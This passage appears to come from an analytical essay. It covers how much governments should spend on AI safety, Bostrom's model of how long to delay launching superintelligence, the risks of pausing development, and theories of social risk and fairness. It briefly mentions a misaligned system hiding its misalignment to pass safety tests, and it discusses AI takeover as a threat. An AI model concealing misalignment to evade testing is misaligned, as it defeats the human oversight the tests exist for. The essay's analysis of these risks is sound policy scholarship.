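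Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI completely safe. With η = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in this future grows by 30 per cent a year, so people living on an eighth of it would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. The first few years would still be very hard, and few governments could impose such a sacrifice.

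They add that even the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk below 0.01 per cent, would justify giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption. But this calculation assumes a 1 per cent risk of immediate extinction and another 1 per cent risk fifty years later, and those probabilities apply only if AI has already taken over. In their illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 1-in-200 chance, so the planner would pay much less before knowing whether one will happen.

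### The case from ordinary government accounting

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more, but their argument doesn't depend on a growth model, a value for future generations or a very high price for life. The ten-year programme they propose against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the US government less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

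Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. They discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, which is more than the cost.

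Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs. The programme also looks better if other countries help pay. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be a bargain for several countries together, since most of the people protected would live outside the United States.

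Pandemics account for about $300 billion of their programme's roughly $320 billion in listed costs. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. By the same cautious calculation, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

The whole programme would cost about 0.13 per cent of GDP a year, a small collective sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley see the low cost as an advantage. They argue that a policy based on the immense value of future generations could require extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges, for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis would rarely require people to pay much more than the protection is worth to them. They think it would also achieve almost as much as the more demanding policy, because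 governments have left so many cheap measures untried.

### What a dollar buys

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of spending lowers the risk from AI. Jones assumes a wide range of possible effects and gives each the same weight. Growiec and Prettner calculate the value of removing the risk completely, which no amount of spending could do. Shulman and Thornley think it plausible that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds consistent with what we know.

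It would be difficult to produce a much better estimate. A highway department can count crashes before and after it installs a barrier, but researchers can't count extinctions in the same way. They can test whether a technique catches deliberately misaligned models and record how much the tests cost, but they have no way to convert the results into a probability of human survival. More tests would help compare techniques, but wouldn't settle how large the total budget should be.

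We can still work backwards and ask how effective spending would have to be. If a life is worth $10 million and only the 330 million Americans count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $33 trillion. Without discounting, the break-even points are:

| Spending | Reduction in the risk of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 330,000 |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP for one year) | 1 in 10,600 |
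| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP for ten years) | 1 in 1,060 |
| $25 trillion (8.1% of GDP for ten years) | 1 in 130 |

The last budget would have to remove about three-quarters of the total risk if that risk is 1 per cent, but only about a thirteenth if it is 10 per cent, which is easier to believe. People who think the danger is small therefore need much stronger evidence that safety spending works before they support a budget of this size. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously could support a budget of $10 billion.

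There may also be too few researchers to spend the money on. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 of them. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people in the world worked on AI alignment in 2022. A government could spend the rest on things other than research, or make the risky activity itself more expensive. Jones mentions taxing GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax might reduce the danger by slowing development even if the research achieved nothing, but the slowdown would also delay the benefits.

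Current spending seems to be far below any of these budgets. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, a total that has surely grown since. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that spending is more than a thousand times too low by Jones's standard. If that claim uses the post's lowest budget, about $290 billion a year, actual spending would be under $290 million. This is a rough guide at best, from an anonymous forum post written with the help of AI, and Jones's standard is probably too high. But even if spending is $290 million a year, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over a decade would more than triple it, and would only need to reduce the risk very slightly to be worth the money.

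## Whether delay is worth the lives it costs

A society can also gain safety by delaying superintelligence, but superintelligence might have saved some of the about 62 million people who die each year. Bostrom, who takes the person-affecting view, asks how long people now alive should want to wait, given that a launch could kill them all.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Worldwide life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy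 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 per cent.

The general condition allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. A constant yearly risk m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀).

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Tolerable risk, same quality of life | Tolerable risk, life twice as good |
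|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

In the bottom row, superintelligence never stops ageing and adds only 20 years of life, but a one-in-three risk of death would still be worth taking by this standard. Jones's models gave lower figures, partly because in them AI at most halves mortality.

The comparison favours launching, because a society that declines to launch today can still do so later, when the risk may be lower.

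### The best moment to launch

Suppose that life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly matter. People then want the best possible chance of living to see the launch and surviving it. If the launch happens at time t, that chance is

e^(−mt) × [1 − p(t)],

where e^(−mt) is the chance of still being alive and p(t) is the risk that the launch kills everyone. Waiting makes a safe launch more likely but leaves fewer people alive to benefit. It is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the percentage of people who die. The best moment comes when the two are equal:

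−p′(t) / [1 − p(t)] = m.

Binder derived this rule in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites. In Binder's model, m stands for the other dangers that could destroy humanity during the wait. Bostrom applies the same logic to ordinary deaths.

If safety work removes a constant fraction r of the remaining risk each year, counted continuously, the rule becomes p = m / (m + r). Take a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, which matches 40 remaining years, and an initial risk of 30 per cent that falls at 25 per cent a year. Launch should come when the risk reaches 0.025 / 0.275 ≈ 9 per cent, after nearly five years:

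| Years waited | Chance of being alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living to launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 18% | 78% |
| 4.8 | 89% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 78% | 2.5% | 76% |
| 20 | 61% | 0.2% | 61% |

Any delay between three and eight years gives a chance within about two percentage points of the maximum, so the exact date matters little within that range. Launching at once lowers the chance by 11 points, so some delay is worthwhile here even without precise figures.

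### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom also counts the years before launch, which changes the threshold only slightly, to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). His model then recommends these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
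| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its value a year. Waiting a year makes a safe launch half a percentage point more likely. But 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of about 1.25 points, which is more than the gain in safety. If the risk instead falls by 99 per cent a year, it is down to 0.5 per cent after twelve months, and further waiting can reduce it only slightly. Long delays are best when progress is between these extremes, so that each year brings a worthwhile improvement and the work takes many years.

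None of these delays lasts until superintelligence is safe. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the launch in the model comes after 9.4 years, when there is still a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies.

The delays are probably too short even for someone who shares Bostrom's values, because he gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but 62 million people actually die each year, or about 0.8 per cent. Most people alive are far from old age and lose little by waiting a few years.

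The best launch date depends on how many people are dying at the time, which the average length of remaining life does not determine. At a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the wait in the worked example rises from nearly five years to about nine, and the risk at launch falls from 9 to 3 per cent. The effect can be much larger in the table, where the recommended delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year rises from eight months to nearly eleven years. The true figure would be slightly lower, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

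### Discounting, long lives and the worst off

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, they change the delay as follows:

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
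| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years of life also add less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years reduces the gain from a much longer life. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. If quality of life stays the same and the only alternative is never to launch, the tolerable risk therefore falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, and even someone who is only mildly impatient should reject a gamble on even odds.

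But impatience can also speed up a launch if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for it. With progress of 10 per cent a year and life equally good before and after launch, a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the risk at which people should launch from about 19 to 15 per cent. If life after launch is ten times as good, the same discount rate raises that threshold from 19 to 32 per cent. Further improvements in life after launch change the threshold little, because people's main concern is already to survive to enjoy it.

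The last row accounts for the fact that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. Bostrom uses health studies to estimate how quickly extra years lose value, and in his main case doubling a person's total years makes them about 1.7 times as valuable. The studies concern lives of ordinary length, so it is unknown whether people would value their eighth century of life in the same way.

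Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later one, so the extra weight usually favours an earlier date. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The argument assumes that the new medicine would reach them soon. His paper leaves out how the benefits would be divided between countries.

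The case for delay depends heavily on who counts as badly off. If about seventy years is a full life and only earlier deaths are a serious misfortune, then young people have the strongest claim, and most of them would do better to wait. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that illness and loneliness may be the only reasons people tire of life at eighty. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two-thirds would give up no more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

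### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not advance at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

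In one of his scenarios, a system is ready today. The risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. The best pause before launch is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

Bostrom assumes that progress slows at exactly these moments. In his model, people do best to wait while safety research is going well and to stop waiting when it stalls. That is sensible advice, but the lengths of the pauses come directly from his assumptions. He has no data on how quickly researchers could make a superintelligence safer, because none of them has had one to study.

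If the burst of progress can start only once the system exists, it can be better to build the system sooner and then pause before launching it, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then. For a present risk of 20 or even 50 per cent, the best policy in the model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

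The weak point of hurrying now and pausing later is that developers may be unable to pause. In the model, the only loss from a faster approach is the safety work that researchers would have done on the way. In a race, it may also bring several developers to the same point at the same time, each afraid to pause while the others continue. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a small number of months. Such a lead might cover the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one. Developers who hurry expecting to pause later therefore need an agreement with their rivals beforehand, or they may hurry and then not pause.

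The launch could also depend on test results instead of a fixed date. In another version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers run a test whenever they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of r fails with probability r. The average initial risk is 50 per cent. Leaving aside the improvement between tests, one pass lowers this estimate to about 20 per cent and one failure raises it to about 80 per cent. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures.

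This only works if dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones, and a system that hid its misalignment would pass. The decision-makers also have to be willing to act on a failure.

Waiting for superintelligence would do less harm if medicine advanced by other means. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could come from narrower, less dangerous AI tools. A new danger, such as AI-designed weapons, would make long pauses more harmful.

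### How a pause could do harm

In the models, people can simply choose the launch date. In practice, somebody has to bring about the delay, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways the attempt could backfire.

A pause can fail because it is too weak. Work may move to secret programmes or to less careful countries. Rules may produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real dangers. If researchers stop training large models but chips and algorithms keep improving, progress may jump when the pause ends, and society will have had less practice with intermediate systems. A pause that comes years too early may also seem pointless, and people may then refuse one when it would help.

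A pause can also go wrong by being too strong. Enforcing it may require surveillance that continues after it is no longer needed, or a temporary halt may become a permanent ban. Bostrom compares the second problem to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another moment. Likewise, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer a few more years of delay.

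The danger depends on who pauses:

| Who pauses | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, alone | Ends by itself when a rival catches up | Its lead may be too short |
| One government | Can last longer | May exempt the military, or continue too long |
| Many governments, by treaty | Leaves fewer places for the work to continue | Some may cheat, or strict enforcement may make the ban permanent |

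Bostrom prefers a pause by the leading developer where possible, and suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if neither were ahead. Developers paused some training in 2026, but these pauses were far shorter than most of the delays in his tables.

He gives no probabilities for the harms, so the list cannot show that pausing is worse than not pausing. Several entries are arguments for a well-designed pause with a clear end date. Some of the harms, such as military control and international rivalry, could also follow from a race. He grants that a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

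### When later generations count

Bostrom once argued the opposite in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he claimed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. That argument counts everyone who might ever live. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future's value, while lowering the risk of losing it all by one percentage point would gain a hundredth in expectation. That reduction in risk would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years.

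The two papers use different values, and Bostrom has not retracted the earlier one. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres distinguishes views on which losing the future makes extinction worse from views on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Someone with the second kind of view can think extinction would be terrible for those who die and still give no weight to the generations that would never exist.

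Counting future people does not justify waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. That comparison is a useful first check, but it omits whether safety work is making progress, which Binder's rule takes into account. Without such progress, however dangerous AI is, waiting adds to the other risks without making AI safer.

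A model on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, indicates the rough size of these risks. It uses median estimates from a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, which put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. If superintelligence removed those other dangers, getting it a year sooner would improve humanity's chances only if the hurry added less than about 0.16 points to the risk from AI.

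These estimates are guesses, but they can be put into the worked example, where a 30 per cent risk falls at 25 per cent a year:

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Risk at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 9% | 5 years |
| Lives of existing people, at the actual death rate | 0.8% | 3% | 9 years |
| Humanity's survival, threatened by other dangers | 0.16% | 0.6% | 15 years |

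With safety progress this fast, people who disagree completely about future generations would still agree on the first nine years of delay. If progress were slower, they would disagree much more about how long to delay.

### What the models leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI, objects that Bostrom's choice of values determines the answer. He calls the policy reckless and complains that Bostrom can disown it by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Bostrom chose to publish that calculation first and to leave the argument about future generations for later work, which Häggström fears may never appear if someone acts on the paper. He also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent.

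Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom measures only the length and quality of life for people who are already alive, when those people want other things too. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people want their children to have families of their own, or want the world to continue after them, and a count of life-years leaves these wishes out.

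Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. Wishes about the living may cancel out in this way, but no obvious wish for an earlier launch offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

Bostrom has said in reply to critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better, more complicated view. He thinks governments act more as if their goal were to benefit existing citizens than to weigh all possible future people equally, since they spend much more on the present population than on distant dangers. Critics answer that a government can care more about the living and still regard extinction as far worse than eight billion separate deaths. Defenders of Bostrom's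 approach reply that if every possible future person counts equally, the interests of everyone alive today count for almost nothing by comparison.

The 97 per cent figure has drawn the most criticism. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic infers that, under the model, it would be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about future generations, a 97 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

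Bostrom replies that he never meant 97 per cent as an acceptable level of risk. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level, and it leaves out important considerations, including fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He adds that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

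The reply is fair about the 97 per cent figure, but the launches recommended under the fuller models also carry large risks. With all three refinements, an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the recommended launch still has a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also less help to a developer that knowingly launches the system than to a government that fails to stop it.

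In the models, failure also means that everyone dies. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But survivors could live under a permanent tyranny, with lives worse than death, and the tolerable chance would then be lower.

Even modest concern for later generations pushes the recommended launch date back. In the worked example, launching after nearly five years gives people now alive their best chance, 81 per cent, with a 9 per cent risk of extinction at launch. If they would give up a tenth of that chance to protect later generations, they could wait about twelve years, which would cut the risk to 1.4 per cent.

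## Whose attitude to risk should decide, and who may be made to bear the cost

Bostrom models the best launch date for an average person, but a few developers or governments will probably make the decision for everyone else. Someone who gambles with their own life bears the loss if the gamble fails, whereas when a society gambles, some members may gain while others lose. A society therefore needs a way to combine its members' interests as well as a way to deal with chance.

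Compare two disasters:

- **The gamble:** there is a 1 per cent chance that all eight billion people die, and otherwise nobody does.
- **The certain loss:** a lottery picks 1 per cent of people, and all 80 million of them die.

Both cases have 80 million expected deaths and give each person a 1 per cent risk of dying, so we cannot distinguish them by either measure.

The gamble may seem worse because it could end humanity and leave nobody to rebuild. Some people also think deaths are worse when they happen at once. Austria observed two days of national mourning after a train accident killed 155 people at Kaprun in 2000. Road accidents killed 552 people there in 2010, but the philosopher Stefansson points out that few would call this a catastrophe.

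The certain loss may seem worse because a tragedy is sure to happen, whereas the gamble will probably harm nobody. The certain loss also divides people into winners and losers, while in the gamble they all share the same fate.

### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that two reasonable requirements leave little room for a concern with equality. The first is that society should maximise the expected value of some measure of how good the outcome is. The second, the Pareto principle, is that an option is better for society if it gives everyone better prospects. If expected utility measures each person's prospects, a society that meets both requirements must rank options by the sum of people's expected utilities, perhaps weighting some people more than others.

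Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 with a case like this one. Ann and Bob both want a prize worth 4 units of well-being. Society can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. The total is 4 either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

People who care about equality must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's requirements. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) explains what goes wrong whichever one they give up. Suppose two regions both have a well-being of 4.5, and a change in the climate will raise one to 9 and lower the other to 1, with equal chances of gaining. Each region's expected well-being is then (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the change is an improvement under a rule based only on each region's prospects. But whichever region gains, the same egalitarians would consider the unequal result worse than 4.5 for both.

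A rule based only on final outcomes has a different fault. One such rule takes the square root of each person's well-being before adding, so that gains to the badly off count for more. Suppose the choice is between everyone getting 4 for certain and an even chance of everyone getting 9 or everyone getting 0. They all prefer the gamble, which gives them 4.5 on average. But the average square root is 1.5 for the gamble and 2 for the certainty, so the rule overrides their unanimous preference, even though nobody could end up worse off than anyone else. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe the egalitarian's choice as one between "irrationality and paternalism".

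Fleurbaey's solution is to find, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average those levels. With square roots, 9 for one region and 1 for the other is as good as 4 for both. Society should therefore reject the change in the climate, since 4 is less than 4.5, and accept the shared gamble, since 4.5 is more than 4.

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the certain loss is as good as everyone getting 0.99² = 0.9801, and the gamble is as good as everyone getting 0.99. The certain loss is therefore about twice as bad. Fleurbaey thinks people want to avoid shared catastrophes whatever the sacrifice only because they worry about later generations. But his framework assumes a fixed list of people, so it leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Anyone who values those unborn people's lives can accept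 his reasoning about the living and still think the gamble far worse than the certain loss.

Under Fleurbaey's method, we also cannot ignore people whom a decision does not affect. Whether the living should take a risk may depend on how well off the dead were, because the risk could create inequality between the living and the dead. He finds this less strange than it sounds. In practice, it would mean avoiding gambles that could leave future people worse off than their ancestors, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability.

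### Sharing risk equally

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found that a preference for sharing risk equally also favours the gamble. Suppose Ann will certainly die and Bob is safe. It seems fairer to give each of them a separate 50 per cent risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but now there is a 1 in 4 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 4 chance that both do. If u(d) is the value to society of an outcome with d deaths, preferring the equal risks means that

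¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), and so ½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

Society must then also prefer an equal chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. Keeney showed that this holds in general, so a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

The proof depends on valuing outcomes only by the number of deaths. By that measure, Ann's certain death is equivalent to a coin toss that decides whether Ann or Bob dies, even though only the coin toss gives them equal risks. Someone could prefer the coin toss because it is fair and still especially want to avoid both dying. A later paper, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore treats the fairness of the process separately from the fairness of the resulting deaths. The gamble and the certain loss are equally fair in process, since everyone faces the same 1 per cent risk in both, so fairness in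 sharing risk is no reason to prefer the gamble.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, add that Keeney's result has limited relevance to real catastrophes because he assumed independent risks. If each of eight billion people faced a separate 1 per cent risk of death, the death toll would almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million, which is practically the same as a certain loss of 80 million. The risks from a misaligned superintelligence would not be independent, because it would endanger everyone at once.

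Survey evidence on people's attitudes to risk is mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports that a majority of people showed catastrophe aversion when they compared one certain death with separate small risks to everyone. But Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of attitudes to social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

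The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows people to be more cautious than expected utility permits. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, by 50 to 49, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational.

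Risk-weighted expected utility is the utility of the worst outcome plus each successive improvement on it weighted by R(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement and R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², the chance of seeing 100 birds gets a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, so the riskier reserve is worth only as much as seeing 25 species for certain. With milder risk aversion, R(p) = p^1.5, it is worth about 35.

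A society that applied R(p) = p² to the share of people who survive would rank the two disasters in the opposite order from Fleurbaey's method:

| Rule | Value of the gamble | Value of the certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fleurbaey's method, with square roots | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Buchak's theory, with R(p) = p² | 0.9801 | 0.99 |

Aversion to inequality makes the certain loss twice as bad, and aversion to risk does the same to the gamble. The choice between them therefore depends on where society applies its caution, as well as on whether it is cautious. If each person applied R to their own chance of survival, they would be indifferent, since that chance is 99 per cent in both cases.

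### Choosing for people who disagree about risk

Buchak proposes that when we choose on someone else's behalf, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

Pettigrew supports a weaker version with the example of a climber who is roped to the seven people she is leading up a mountain, so that if she falls, they all fall. Bad weather is coming, and she has no time to consult them, but she knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because cautious people's preferences deserve extra weight when a choice could harm them. But he would not give them a veto. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations if the great majority want them, even though a reasonable person could be cautious enough to oppose them.

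Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people without their consent explains the climbing case better. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but probably helpful operation without knowing how cautious the patient is, because the patient has consented. They argue that this duty fits common intuitions better than extra weight for the cautious does, without insisting that the duty exists.

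They also doubt that we usually have much reason to consult other people's attitudes to risk, though they make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies. A government that decides whether to allow superintelligence is acting for its citizens, so it could reasonably ask how much danger they would accept. A company has no such mandate, which is one reason to leave the decision to governments.

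Future people's attitudes to risk are harder to take into account because our choices affect who those people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent choosing between having a child now, whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and having a different child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk will therefore favour the other choice. A decision about superintelligence could raise the same problem for whole generations.

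### When the future might be terrible

Pettigrew also argues that caution can count against preserving humanity. He considers four possible futures, with value measured in years of extremely happy life:

| Future | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

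In the long futures, ten billion people are alive at a time for a billion years. Suppose a charity can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. By ordinary expected value, this gains about a billion years of extremely happy life.

With R(p) = p^1.5, however, the long happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, and the long miserable one gets 15 in 100 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much, although it is a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so by this calculation it is worse than doing nothing, and hastening extinction is better than doing nothing. Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this. He says many people will see it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind the calculation, and he takes no position himself.

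The result depends partly on what makes a future good. A happy future might contain art and science that are valuable in themselves, while a miserable one contains nothing equally bad to match them. To reverse the result in Pettigrew's model, such goods would have to make the happy future about three times as valuable, or about nine times if R(p) = p^1.6. The conclusion is therefore very sensitive to the measure of caution, which nobody knows how to set for a whole society.

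Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object, more practically, that people who fear a terrible future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that makes a good future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, however cautious one is. They also point out that a painless, voluntary end to humanity is not realistic, and that the available routes to extinction, such as war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in misery or under AI control. So even someone who accepts Pettigrew's calculation has no reason to welcome a careless launch of superintelligence.

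### Justifying the burden to each person

All the rules above combine people's interests and then judge the result. Another view is that anyone who exposes a person to danger owes that person a justification, and that it is not enough for others to gain more than that person loses.

Whether a launch can meet this standard depends on how long people would otherwise live. Suppose a safe superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, and the only alternative is never to have it. The highest risk of death that each person could accept for their own sake is then:

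| Years left without superintelligence | Ordinary expected years | With R(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 70% |
| 40 | 33% | 18% |
| 60 | 25% | 13% |

Age and health matter more than attitude to risk. A cautious person with two years left to live would accept a far greater danger than a bold person with sixty. Launching superintelligence could be justified to all of them if the risk were 10 per cent, provided they would receive the benefits. People accept danger from other people's cars partly because they use the roads themselves. Someone in a poor country who would share the risk of superintelligence but not receive the medicine it made possible has no such reason to accept it.

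The table leaves out the option of waiting. If a few years of safety work would cut the risk from 10 to 3 per cent, people with decades ahead of them can fairly ask why the developers won't wait. But the person with two years left would probably die during the wait. This is why giving extra weight to the worst off, as Bostrom does, usually favours an earlier launch.

A defender of delay can argue that disease kills this person, whereas a failed launch would kill people who were otherwise safe, and that the duty not to endanger others is usually stronger than the duty to rescue them. This is a good defence for a company that pauses its own work, but a weaker one for a government that forbids everyone else to continue. The government would be blocking a possible rescue, not just failing to provide one.

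Requiring that a decision be justified to each person can't mean giving each person a veto, because somebody would veto the launch, somebody else would veto the delay, and society has to do one or the other. A workable version of the requirement would have decision-makers show those who lose most that every available alternative would either have treated them no better or have placed a comparable burden on someone else.

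### How much the future can ask

People who want a long delay for the sake of future generations are asking some of the living to give up their remaining years. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen examines how much morality can demand of people for such a purpose.

He begins with a simple economic model in which every generation is the same size and its savings earn a yearly return i. The chance of extinction each year is δ. If every generation's well-being counts equally, the share of output that people should save is approximately

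(i − δ) / (ηi).

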